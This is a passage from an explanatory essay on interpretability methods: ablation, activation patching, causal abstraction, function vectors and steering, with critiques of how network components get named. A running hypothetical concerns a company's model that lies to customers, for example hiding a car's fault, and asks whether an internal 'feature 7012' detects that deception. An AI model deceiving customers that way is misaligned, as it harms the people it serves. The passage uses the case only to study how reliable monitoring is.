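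The 1,565 harmless removals are no easier to interpret. Those transistors may be essential to a game that nobody tested, or to something that happens after a game starts.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the lesions if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can get closer to this condition than neuroscientists can, by writing thousands of prompts that differ in one small respect. But they still have to know which operations a prompt requires, and they had the same difficulty with the localizer stories about beliefs and photographs.

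Jonas and Kording discuss one standard for understanding a part of a system, which is to describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other accurately enough that an artificial part could replace it. Lesioning the part does not provide any of these descriptions. Jonas and Kording also recall a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, in which biologists study radios by shooting metal particles at many identical sets and recording which damaged parts go with which faults.

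### Damage that spreads

Removing a component also changes what every later component receives, which can make the result misleading. According to Hu and colleagues, Timothy Otchy and colleagues found that briefly silencing a song region in zebra finches disrupted their singing at once, while permanently destroying the same region caused only temporary problems. The sudden silencing had disrupted the circuits downstream, so it did not isolate what the region itself contributes. Anyone who saw only that result would have wrongly concluded that a finch can't sing without the region.

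Ablating part of a trained network is more like temporarily silencing part of a brain than permanently lesioning it, because the remaining weights stay fixed and the later layers can't adjust to the loss. Researchers can let them adjust by retraining the network. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) uses ablation followed by retraining as one of its measures of how much individual connections matter. But a retrained network may have learned a new way of doing the task, so its recovery doesn't show that the original network could do the task without the missing part.

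The result also depends on what replaces the component's output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit Paul Michel and colleagues with introducing head ablation in 2019. Michel's group set the outputs of BERT's 144 attention heads to zero and found that most heads contributed little. But a head may never output zero in normal use, so later layers may fail because their input is unusual. Han and colleagues gave this as their reason for swapping in activations from a similar problem instead.

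Many researchers now replace a component's output with its average, which is usually less disruptive. But the average can also be a value the component never outputs. If a component outputs 10 for singular nouns and −10 for plural ones, its average is about 0. The choice of replacement made little difference for the neurons Han and colleagues studied, but a researcher can find that out only by trying more than one.

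### Damage that later components repair

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that after they ablated attention heads in language models, later components partly compensated for the loss. Hu and colleagues add that the amount of this self-repair varies between inputs.

Suppose a head normally adds 2 points to the score of the right answer. When researchers ablate it, the later heads receive a different input and add 1.5 points more than usual, so the score falls by only 0.5. On another input the later heads might add nothing extra, and the score would fall by the full 2 points. The average drop over many inputs therefore depends on both how much the head contributes and how well other heads can replace it. If researchers rank heads by this average, a head that contributes a lot can rank below one that contributes little, because other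 heads make up for its removal.

Neuroscientists have sometimes exposed this sort of compensation by adding a second lesion. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in a motor area become active on both sides of its brain. Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its activity quickly returned to the earlier pattern once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the time the mouse was due to move. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. An experimenter who had silenced only one side might have thought the plan was stored somewhere else.

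### Removing one copy of many

Sometimes nothing has to compensate for a removed component, because others were already doing the same job. Kadem and Zheng point out that when two components are redundant in this way, either one seems unimportant if removed alone, but both seem essential if removed together. A component's importance therefore depends on which others are present.

In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which some units have a built-in logical form. Each of these units takes two learned properties, A and B, with values between 0 and 1, and computes both A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). One unit in the first layer is unusually easy to name because it separates common function tokens, such as "the" and the comma, from content words such as "Nintendo".

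Removing this unit changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats. A rise of 0.001 nats would lower the probability the model gives to the correct next token by only about a tenth of a percent on a typical token, so by the usual test the unit does nothing.

Oskin then removed the direction that the unit shares with many others. If h is the layer's output and d is a direction of length 1, the new output is

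h′ = h − (h · d)d

Removing direction d takes out everything the layer writes along it, whichever units it came from. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did, and the damage was somewhat concentrated on function words. For a second unit, which responds to sentence boundaries, the increase was 228 times that of a random direction. So the model uses these distinctions, although it doesn't need either unit. Oskin concludes that activity in such a unit is still good evidence that a feature the model uses is present. The unit could therefore serve as a monitor, even though switching it off would achieve nothing.

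The ratios may exaggerate the effect. The layer's output has 768 dimensions, so removing one random direction probably does little damage, and 148 times as much could still be modest. A fairer comparison would have been a direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along the one studied. The model is also small and has a non-standard design.

He found the same pattern on a larger scale. Removing the logical units from one layer at a time raised the loss by amounts that added up to about 3.5 nats, but removing them from all twelve layers at once raised it by 5.16 nats, because the layers could no longer compensate for one another. Removing the same number of ordinary units at random raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the 5.16-nat increase has little to do with the units' logical form.

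Other evidence for redundancy is weaker than it first appears. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Jane and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a coin to", where the right answer is "Jane". He trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from such sentences and found features that respond when a particular name is the answer. With the fifteen most selective features removed together, the model was still right on 98% of test sentences, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways. But the top ten features belong to ten different names, and each mainly affects sentences about its own name. Removing all fifteen therefore probably takes away not much more than one relevant feature for any given sentence.

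### Selectivity and importance

Top examples cannot replace ablation, because the most selective components are not always the most important. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues removed single units and directions from neural networks and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity, meaning how much more it responds to one class of input than to the others. Selectivity did not predict how much a unit contributed to the network's performance on new examples.

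This result doesn't show that the names given to single units are wrong, though people often cite it against naming them. Bolei Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, but they measured accuracy on each class separately and found that accuracy on particular classes depends mostly on a small number of units. The two findings are compatible. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, if removing a unit made just one class completely unrecognisable, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. It could fall much further if the removal made every image slightly harder to recognise. Accuracy on buses is therefore a much better test of a name like "bus detector" than overall accuracy.

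Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain*, examined selective units in 35 trained image networks. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded far more strongly to faces than to each of five other kinds of picture. Trained networks reliably had units that met this standard for faces, bodies and scenes. None of the 20 untrained networks had such units, so this kind of selectivity passes the random-network test that many probes and automatic labels fail.

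They then used each network's activations to predict how category-selective regions of the human brain would respond to pictures. Removing all the selective units hardly affected the predictions, while using only those units made them much worse. Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task. The study doesn't quite show that, because its task was to predict brain scans, not to recognise anything. A network might need its face units to recognise faces even if its other units are enough to predict brain activity. The model that AlKhamissi and colleagues tested did need its face units to recognise faces.

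Dipani and Ratan Murty also found that a different set of localizer pictures picked out very different units in the same network, much as different stories had picked out different "theory-of-mind" units.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares two kinds of sparse autoencoder feature in an image transformer. One kind comes from the activations, as usual, and the other from estimates of how much each part of the network contributes to the output. In the late layers, the features that drove the classification increasingly differed from the most active ones. Some of the most active features became inhibitory, lowering the class's score, which a label based on top activations would not show.

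Munigety reports an inverse relationship between selectivity and importance. For each of his ten most selective features, he divided its average activity when its name was the right answer by its activity when the same name was the wrong one. He compared this ratio with how far ablation reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The correlation was −0.56. Here are five of the ten:

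| Feature's name | Selectivity ratio | Effect of ablation (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

With only ten features, a correlation at least this strong would appear almost one time in ten even if there were no real relationship. Munigety writes that the three most selective features had the three smallest effects, but in his own figures Dan, the least selective of the ten, had the third-smallest effect. Because he chose all ten for their high selectivity, the comparison can't establish whether selective features matter more than unselective ones. It does show that a feature can be an excellent detector but only a minor cause. Ablating the Sid feature had less than a third of the effect of ablating the Jane feature, though Sid was about 17 times as selective.

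Selectivity is sometimes a good guide to what the network uses, as with AlKhamissi and colleagues' face units, and sometimes a bad one. Nobody yet has a rule for predicting which it will be, so researchers have to do the ablation.

### Double dissociation

Suppose that ablating component C lowers a model's arithmetic score by 40 points and its spelling score by 2. C may have a special role in arithmetic, or arithmetic may be so fragile that damage almost anywhere in the model would hurt it more than spelling.

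Neuropsychologists deal with this by looking for a double dissociation, which requires a second component, D, whose removal harms spelling but leaves arithmetic almost intact. If arithmetic were just more fragile than spelling, removing D should have hurt arithmetic more too. Together, the two results rule out a general difference in difficulty, which experiments on C alone could not do. They also rule out C and D being interchangeable.

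Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found that image networks trained without category labels still developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Lesioning these units produced selective and dissociable deficits in recognition. This is good evidence that the selectivity is not only a by-product, and it supports naming groups of units after the categories they serve.

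A double dissociation can show that two components handle different inputs, but even a clean one doesn't show what either component does. For example, ablating Munigety's Jane feature weakens the answer "Jane" and hardly affects "Tom", and ablating the Tom feature does the reverse. It is more likely that both features play the same part in one mechanism, which carries whichever name is the answer, than that the model has a separate mechanism for each name.

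The microprocessor example raises the same problem for broader names. If only Donkey Kong needed one transistor and only Space Invaders needed another, the two would show a perfect double dissociation. Yet each transistor could be part of a simple circuit whose function is unrelated to the game's content. Double dissociations between "retrieval" and "recall", or between "theory of mind" and "arithmetic", are open to the same doubt, because each task combines several operations.

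Researchers can test a name better by predicting more than a fall in a score. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation first, then deriving where the effect should appear and which later quantities should and shouldn't change. If a head carries a name from an earlier sentence, ablating it should make the model mix up names but still answer with one. If the head recognises that the answer has to be a person, ablating it should make the model start producing words that aren't names. Accuracy might fall by the same amount in both cases, so the type of error distinguishes them better than the score does.

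### From the errors back to the damage

Neurologists often reason in the opposite direction, from a patient's errors to the probable site of the damage. In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tried this on an AI model, where they could check the answer. Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, and clinicians commonly test for it by asking patients to name pictures. The researchers gave a 175-picture test to LLaVA-Vicuna 13B, a model that accepts images and text.

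They damaged one of the model's 40 language layers at a time by multiplying some of its weights by (1 + ε), where ε is random noise. By varying the layer, the share of units affected and the strength of the noise, they produced 4,840 damaged versions. They sorted the answers into types, as clinicians do. For example, "goat" for a picture of a sheep is a semantic error, and an invented word is a neologism. They then trained a second network to infer the damage from the error rates and other measurements of the answers.

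This network identified the exact layer 14.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, and came within five layers 77.6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for guessing. It estimated the share of damaged units reasonably well. The task was hard partly because the design included a damage level of 0%. This left the model intact in 440 of the 4,840 versions, where no method could tell which layer had been "damaged".

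To check the estimates, Yang and colleagues applied the predicted damage to a fresh copy of the model. In 81.4% of cases, this closely reproduced the original pattern of errors. Predicting the exact layer correctly made no detectable difference (p = 0.27), so damage to different layers can evidently produce much the same errors. If a researcher had damaged only layer 20, seen many semantic errors and named it "the semantic layer", damaging layer 17 might have justified giving that layer the same name.

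The errors still contain some information about location, since a wrong prediction was usually close to the right layer. When the researchers replaced the predicted layer with a random one, the share of close matches fell from 79.9% to 62.8%. Replacing the predicted severity with the average severity lowered it further, to 42.4%. The errors are therefore a better guide to how badly the model was damaged than to where. The first three layers were much easier to identify than the middle ones (36% against 12%). Yang and colleagues, who tested only one model, suggest that the middle layers are functionally redundant, but they concede that their measurements of the errors may have been too crude to tell those layers apart.

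A neurologist's inference from errors to damage also depends on how likely the other explanations are. Yang and colleagues damaged every layer equally often, so each had a prior probability of one in forty. Strokes don't affect all brain regions equally often, and real patients rarely have damage confined to one well-defined region. A network that makes errors in use may have no damaged layer.

In a companion study, *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared the errors of a damaged LLaVA model with those of stroke patients. They trained a statistical model to predict the location of a patient's brain damage from the patient's errors, then gave it LLaVA's errors. They compared each predicted lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to LLaVA's. The match was better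 than chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions.

This is weak evidence about the language model's own organisation. The statistical model had learned from patients which lesions go with which errors, so its prediction for a given set of errors should resemble the lesions of patients who make similar errors. That would be true even if somebody had made up a plausible list of error rates without using a language model. The result does show that the damaged language model makes errors in recognisably human proportions, but Fridriksson and colleagues say that such a match doesn't imply a shared mechanism. It also doesn't establish which layer of LLaVA should be called its Broca's area.

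### Needed for this behaviour, on these inputs

A well-controlled ablation shows that a component is causally relevant to the behaviour tested. Top-activating examples and probes can't show this, and for some purposes it is enough. An engineer who wants a smaller model may only need to know which heads they can remove without hurting its performance.

A component's measured importance can change even when the behaviour tested changes only slightly. Munigety changed the wording of his sentences from "Tom gave a coin to" to "it was Tom who handed a coin to". GPT-2 still chose the right name. The ten features were still strongly active, and each one still perfectly separated sentences where its name was the answer from sentences that didn't contain the name. But the average effect of ablating a feature fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42, and for the Sid feature it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A researcher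 who started with the reworded sentences would have found that the Sid feature detected the name perfectly but the model hardly used it.

As with neuron 221, an accurate description would have to mention the kind of input, for example "removing it lowers the preference for 'Sid' in sentences of the first form".

The same applies to the company with feature 7012. Suppose the company ablates the feature and its model lies half as often in tests, while an equally disruptive ablation of another feature does not change how often it lies. The company has learned that 7012 contributes to lying in those tests. But if the feature responds to accusations, the model may be lying less only because it no longer detects them and so has nothing to deny. Ablating 7012 could then be a useful way to reduce lying in disputes with customers, but it would not reduce lying that occurs before anyone has accused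 the model.

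## Names tested by moving or replacing an activation

Ablation tests a name by removing a component's contribution. Researchers can also change what the component holds and use the name to predict the result. Someone who thinks a component holds the sum of two numbers should be able to predict the network's answer when the component holds a different sum.

### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. The hypothesis is that some location L holds the sum of the first two numbers, and that a later step adds the third. To test this, researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activation at L. They then run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the activation at L with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, L now holds 9 instead of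 3, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

This is activation patching, and it is more informative than steering the same location. Suppose the activation at L moves steadily in one direction as the sum grows. Adding a little of that direction could raise the output from 6 to 7 whether L held the sum of the first two numbers, only the first number, or the total of all three, so the result would fit all three names. Patching separates these possibilities, because the output would be 15 if L held the total and 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if L held only the first number.

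The choice of source numbers matters too. Each source number is 3 more than the number it replaces, so the output would also be 9 if L held only the second number or only the third. With 4, 7 and 9 as the source, the output would be 9 if L held the first number, 11 if it held the second, 12 if it held the third, 14 if it held the sum of the first two, and 20 if it held the total.

### A label as a variable in an algorithm

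Causal abstraction, the theory behind this test, treats a label as a variable in a proposed algorithm. Here the algorithm first computes P = x + y and then outputs P + z, and the label says that L plays the part of P. An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. The algorithm runs on b, except that P takes the value it has on s. Call the result A(b, P←s), and call the result of the matching swap in the network N(b, L←s). The label is right if

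N(b, L←s) = A(b, P←s)

for every pair of inputs. This is a stricter requirement than decodability. A probe might be able to read the third number from L as well, but if the equation always holds, the network doesn't use L to carry that number.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT model that got 88% of the problems right partly matched the logical algorithm behind them, while a network of an older design that got 46% right didn't match it at all.

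Since a partial match is the usual result, researchers report the share of swaps that come out as the algorithm says they should. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write this interchange accuracy as

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b, L←s) = A(b, P←s)]

where the sum runs over the pairs (b, s) in a dataset D, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, who describe ablation, patching and steering within the same framework, point out that if b and s are always the same input, this is just the network's ordinary accuracy.

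Pairs of different inputs can cause a similar problem. If P has the same value on both, the swap should change nothing, so a location that does nothing will pass. For two numbers drawn at random from 1 to 10, this happens in about 7% of pairs. For a yes-or-no label such as "the speaker is lying", it happens in half the pairs from a balanced set, so such a location in an accurate network would score about 50%. Researchers should therefore score only the pairs in which the swap ought to change the answer, or at least report them separately.

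Pîslar and colleagues ran the three-number experiment. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then tested seven labels at each layer: each number alone, the sum of each pair, and the total. Up to layer 4, the single numbers scored highly, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the total did. In between, no pair fitted perfectly, though "first plus second" did better than the other two, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't see the third number while it processes the second. They concluded that these layers hold different quantities for different inputs, and proposed combining several algorithms with a rule for when each applies. The name would then state the condition under which it applies, much as Klein wanted for brain regions.

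The label "total of all three" scored 100% at every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added any of the numbers, because the swap replaced everything that mattered for the answer. If a layer holds 4, 5 and 6 separately and researchers swap in all three, the network will output 15, just as it would if the layer held 15. Pîslar and colleagues call this label trivial. The vacuum-cleaner patch worked for much the same reason, since it brought in most of the information from a network's audio input.

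Scores also depend on how freely researchers can search for the variable. A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the activations to find the directions whose swaps work best. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the search can use any reversible transformation. Roughly, the transformation can identify the input that produced an activation, calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give that output. In one experiment, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

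Limiting the search to rotations prevents this but assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and researchers know of some exceptions. An untrained network is therefore a useful control, as it was for probes and automatic labels.

### A pathway the network does not normally use

A search for a single direction can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found directions that change the output as expected from their names, but only by activating a normally dormant pathway.

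Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units, which hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit does the copying. The first varies with the input but is disconnected, since the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, researchers change only the part of the activation that lies along v:

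h_new = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v

Let the base input be 1, the source input 5, and v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which points equally along the first two units. Patching along v changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit instead also gives 5. In the patch along v, the disconnected first unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant second unit carries it to the output, although neither unit contributes to the output in a normal run.

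Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of two-name sentence as Munigety. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two sets but contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues searched it for a direction that would reverse the signal when patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

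| Patched at layer 8 | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

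A loss of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average. In the feed-forward block, the disconnected part is the part that the block's output weights map to zero, which covers at least three quarters of the dimensions. Without that part, the direction in the block loses most of its effect, and patching the whole block slightly increases the model's preference for the right name. The direction in the residual stream does well in both comparisons. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so training can't be what makes such directions possible.

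This matters for claims about where a model stores a fact. Makelov and colleagues found single directions in GPT-2 XL that could make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and here too the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. They then showed that ROME, a method for editing facts by changing a layer's weights, does nearly the same thing as such a patch. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, as Peter Hase and colleagues had already observed, so a successful edit is not a good reason to say that the layer stores it.

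### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think such directions are simply facts about how networks represent things. They applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees does the copying. Part of that unit's direction also has no effect on the output. When they removed that part, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction failed the test.

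The genuine direction gives 1.8 only if what remains of it is left at its reduced length. If it is stretched back to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it gives 5 again. But the misleading direction then gives 5 too, because in such a small network the two directions become identical once the disconnected part is removed. Without the stretching, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's 1.8. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that this test can't define an illusion. The case against the direction in GPT-2 is stronger, because it also includes the patch of the whole block and the experiment with random weights.

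They also regard a switch rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model. They argue that the percentage loss of preference can mislead, because a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a loss of about 50%. That is a fair warning, but GPT-2 started with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. A loss of 46.7% reduces them to about 6 to 1, which is a large change for one direction in one block.

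Their objection to the experiment on facts is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues found each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model produce one particular answer, so it may have nothing to do with how the model recalls facts in general.

The two groups agree on where the label "name position" belongs. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% in the feed-forward block. Each attention head in layer 8 scored 0% when tested alone. The two heads that lowered accuracy the most when left out of the group scored under 20% together, so "position head" would be a misleading name for either of them.

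### Function vectors

In all these experiments, the base and the source belong to the same task. But if an activation stands for an operation such as "addition" or "antonym", as its label suggests, moving it into a different kind of prompt should make the model perform that operation there.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave language models prompts with several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. They averaged each attention head's output over many such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer defined a task, replaced one head's output with its average from the original prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they took the ten heads with the largest effects and added up their averages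 for each task. They call each sum a function vector.

Adding a function vector to GPT-J's activations on a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. With shuffled examples, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary prose. When the prompt was "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, the model never gave the word's opposite without the vector, but did so 61.1% of the time with it.

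"Antonym vector" is thus a well-supported name, although the vector leads later layers to find the opposite rather than finding it itself, and has much less effect when added near the end of the network. The names for the attention heads it comes from are less well supported. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats these heads as a different mechanism from induction heads, which also help models learn from examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) chose the heads by another method, and on one task only two of the ten were the same. The vectors from the new set worked at least as well, so whether a head counts as one of the ten "function-vector heads" depends partly on the selection method.

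### Quirke's transfer test

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether attention heads that do well on the usual tests also carry an operation that researchers can move. He tested versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times.

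He began by ablating heads to find those whose removal hurt performance on one kind of question more than on the others. He tested 18 combinations of model and question type, including a control set of factual questions, and found a clearly selective set of five heads in 13 of them. A simple probe could also read the type of question from the selected heads' activations, with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.93, but it did at least as well with random heads from the same layers.

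Next he ablated the heads and restored their original activations, either only while the model read the prompt or only while it answered. This separates heads that help process a question from heads that help produce the answer. Restoring Qwen's most selective arithmetic head during the answer repaired all the damage, while restoring it during the prompt repaired 2%, so this head helps produce the answer. Ablating it caused about as many wrong answers to other questions, mostly about clock times, as to arithmetic questions, so "arithmetic head" would have been a bad name.

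Qwen's leading head for clock times looked much more promising. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, leaving about 15% of its original probability, while the largest drop on any other kind of question was 0.486. Restoring the leading head during the prompt repaired 82% of the damage done by ablating it. These results would fit a head that signals to the rest of the model whether to add or subtract hours.

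Quirke then moved the head's activation from a question that required addition into a matching one that required subtraction. For example, the source question might be what time it is three hours after seven, and the target what time it is three hours before seven. If the head carries "add", the patch should move the model's answer from 4 towards 10. The patch raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as probable. But a control patch, from a prompt that required the same operation as the target and differed in other ways, raised it by 1.338, or about 3.8 times. With all five heads, the rise was 1.328 for the patch and 1.600 for the control. Other candidate answers also became more probable, including impossible ones. The patch seems to have carried over the general context of the source prompt, and the result can be explained without assuming that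 the head holds "addition".

None of the other promising components passed either:

| Model and question type | Component | Damage repaired during the prompt | Change in log-probability of the source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Leading head | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | Third head | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | Second head | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | Third head | 104% | −0.02 |
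| Mistral, dates | Leading head | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | All five heads | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | Leading head | 95% | +0.126 |
| Mistral, comparison | All five heads | 83% | +0.088 |

In the Mistral comparisons, the controls produced about as much change as the patches. The other changes were close to zero or in the wrong direction.

A method that never detects an operation would also produce this table, so Quirke tried to recover states that he had independent reason to think were there. He built a function vector for comparison questions and added it to Qwen on a prompt that didn't say which comparison to make. Success rose from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at 0.00. This is a serious gap because the transfer test on heads also requires the patch to override an explicit request.

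For a closer control, Quirke trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. The models differed only in their random starting weights. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one held the choice of operation in a compact state that he could swap. In that model, adding the right direction overrode the requested operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best control. Quirke counts the other two models as inconclusive. The result shows that a direction in the residual stream of a toy model can override the requested operation, but such a direction is quite different from an attention head in Qwen.

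Quirke acknowledges the experiment's limits. He ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 questions of each kind and fixed wording. He mostly reports single estimates for the heads, without margins of error. The operation might also be in feed-forward blocks, the residual stream, or more heads than he moved, so the experiment doesn't establish that these models lack a portable "add" state. It shows that a head can be necessary, readable and able to repair its own ablation without giving researchers good reason to name it after an operation.

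In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) use more modest names. They multiply each head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and call the head facilitating, interfering or irrelevant depending on whether the model does the task better with it, better without it, or about equally well either way. Even these labels changed between fits with different random starts. Across ten fits, 84% of heads facilitated or interfered in at least one, but on questions about syntax fewer than 2% facilitated in all ten. Apparently, several different sets of heads can do the same job.

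### What steering adds

Unlike top examples and probes, steering tests how a direction affects later layers, and it doesn't require a matching source prompt. If strengthening a "French" direction makes a model write in French, the model's outputs support the name, as well as the inputs that activate the direction.

A direction can steer the model without playing any part in its normal behaviour. In the toy network that copies its input, adding 1 to the dormant unit raises the output by 2, while adding 1 to the unit that does the copying raises it by only 1. A researcher who relied on steering would therefore mistake the dormant unit for the one that does the copying.

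Steering can also fail along a direction that a probe reads easily. Quirke gave Qwen problems of the form (a ± b) × c and found a direction from which a probe could easily read whether the first step was addition or subtraction. He added this direction while the model wrote its answers, at strengths that measurably affected the output. The model gave the answer for the other operation in 0 of 32 trials each way, and again in 0 of 32 with (a ± b) + c. Statistically, this rules out a success rate above about 11%. Steering one way hardly affected the multiplication problems, so that half of the result is weaker. He also had no positive control at that layer.

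A smaller effect can be mistaken for success. In another Qwen head, Quirke found a group of directions related to choosing the largest or smallest item. Adding them at increasing strengths steadily raised the log-probability of the source answer, by up to 0.222. But adding them changed no answers on ten questions where the model was nearly undecided, and a control with the same answer but a different operation changed the scores about as much.

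The direction of a change is weak evidence for a name because many names predict the same direction. Suppose the company strengthens feature 7012 and its model makes more false statements. The feature might represent an intention to deceive, fiction, role play or being accused of something. Strengthening it might also just disrupt the model enough to cause mistakes. If an increase in false statements is equally likely under all of these explanations, observing it gives a Bayes factor of 1 between any two of them.

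Disruption alone can change log-probabilities by a large amount. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 97%, all the other answers share 3%. A disturbance that lowers the right answer to 90% leaves 10% for the others, and if they gain in proportion, each one's log-probability rises by 1.2. A researcher who looked only at the answer the label predicts would see a large rise even though no relevant information had moved.

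### Controls that separate the names

A matched control keeps everything about an intervention the same except the property the label refers to, so the right control depends on which other explanation seems plausible.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The patch carries the source's general context | Patch from a prompt that differs in context but requires the target's own operation |
| The patch carries the answer | Patch from a prompt with the same answer but a different operation |
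| Any disturbance would have this effect | Make a random change of the same size |
| The component holds a related quantity | Choose inputs for which the two labels predict different outputs |
| The patch uses a normally silent pathway | Patch the whole component, and patch the direction without its disconnected part |
| The search created the match | Run the same search on an untrained network |

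*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a model's explanations of its own answers. To show that an explanation draws on a cue in the prompt, researchers have to show that it depends on which cue was there, not just on the answer the cue led to or the words the cue occupied. Three methods gave favourable results in that study, but none provided sufficient evidence without a control to distinguish these possibilities.

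Changing the source prompt is less useful for a single feature such as 7012, because the feature's activation is just one number. If it is equally active in a lie and in an honest reply to an accusation, patching it from either transcript has the same effect. The company has to vary the situation it patches into instead. It could strengthen the feature while the model is selling a car with a hidden fault to a customer who has made no accusations. If 7012 represents deception, the model should hide the fault more often than it does after an equally disruptive change to another feature. If 7012 represents accusation, the model should start to defend itself against charges the customer never made.

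## Names that were revised, disputed or upheld

The experiments on feature 7012 are imaginary, but several real components were named long enough ago that other researchers have retested them with new inputs and interventions. Some of the original names proved too narrow, others proved too strong, and one has needed hardly any correction.

### From "negative name mover" to "copy suppression"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the two-name sentences used later by Munigety and by Makelov and colleagues. They wanted to trace how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the attention heads that act directly on the answer, they replaced a head's output with its output from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but passed the replacement only to the model's final scores. Later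 heads still received the original output, so the change did not affect them.

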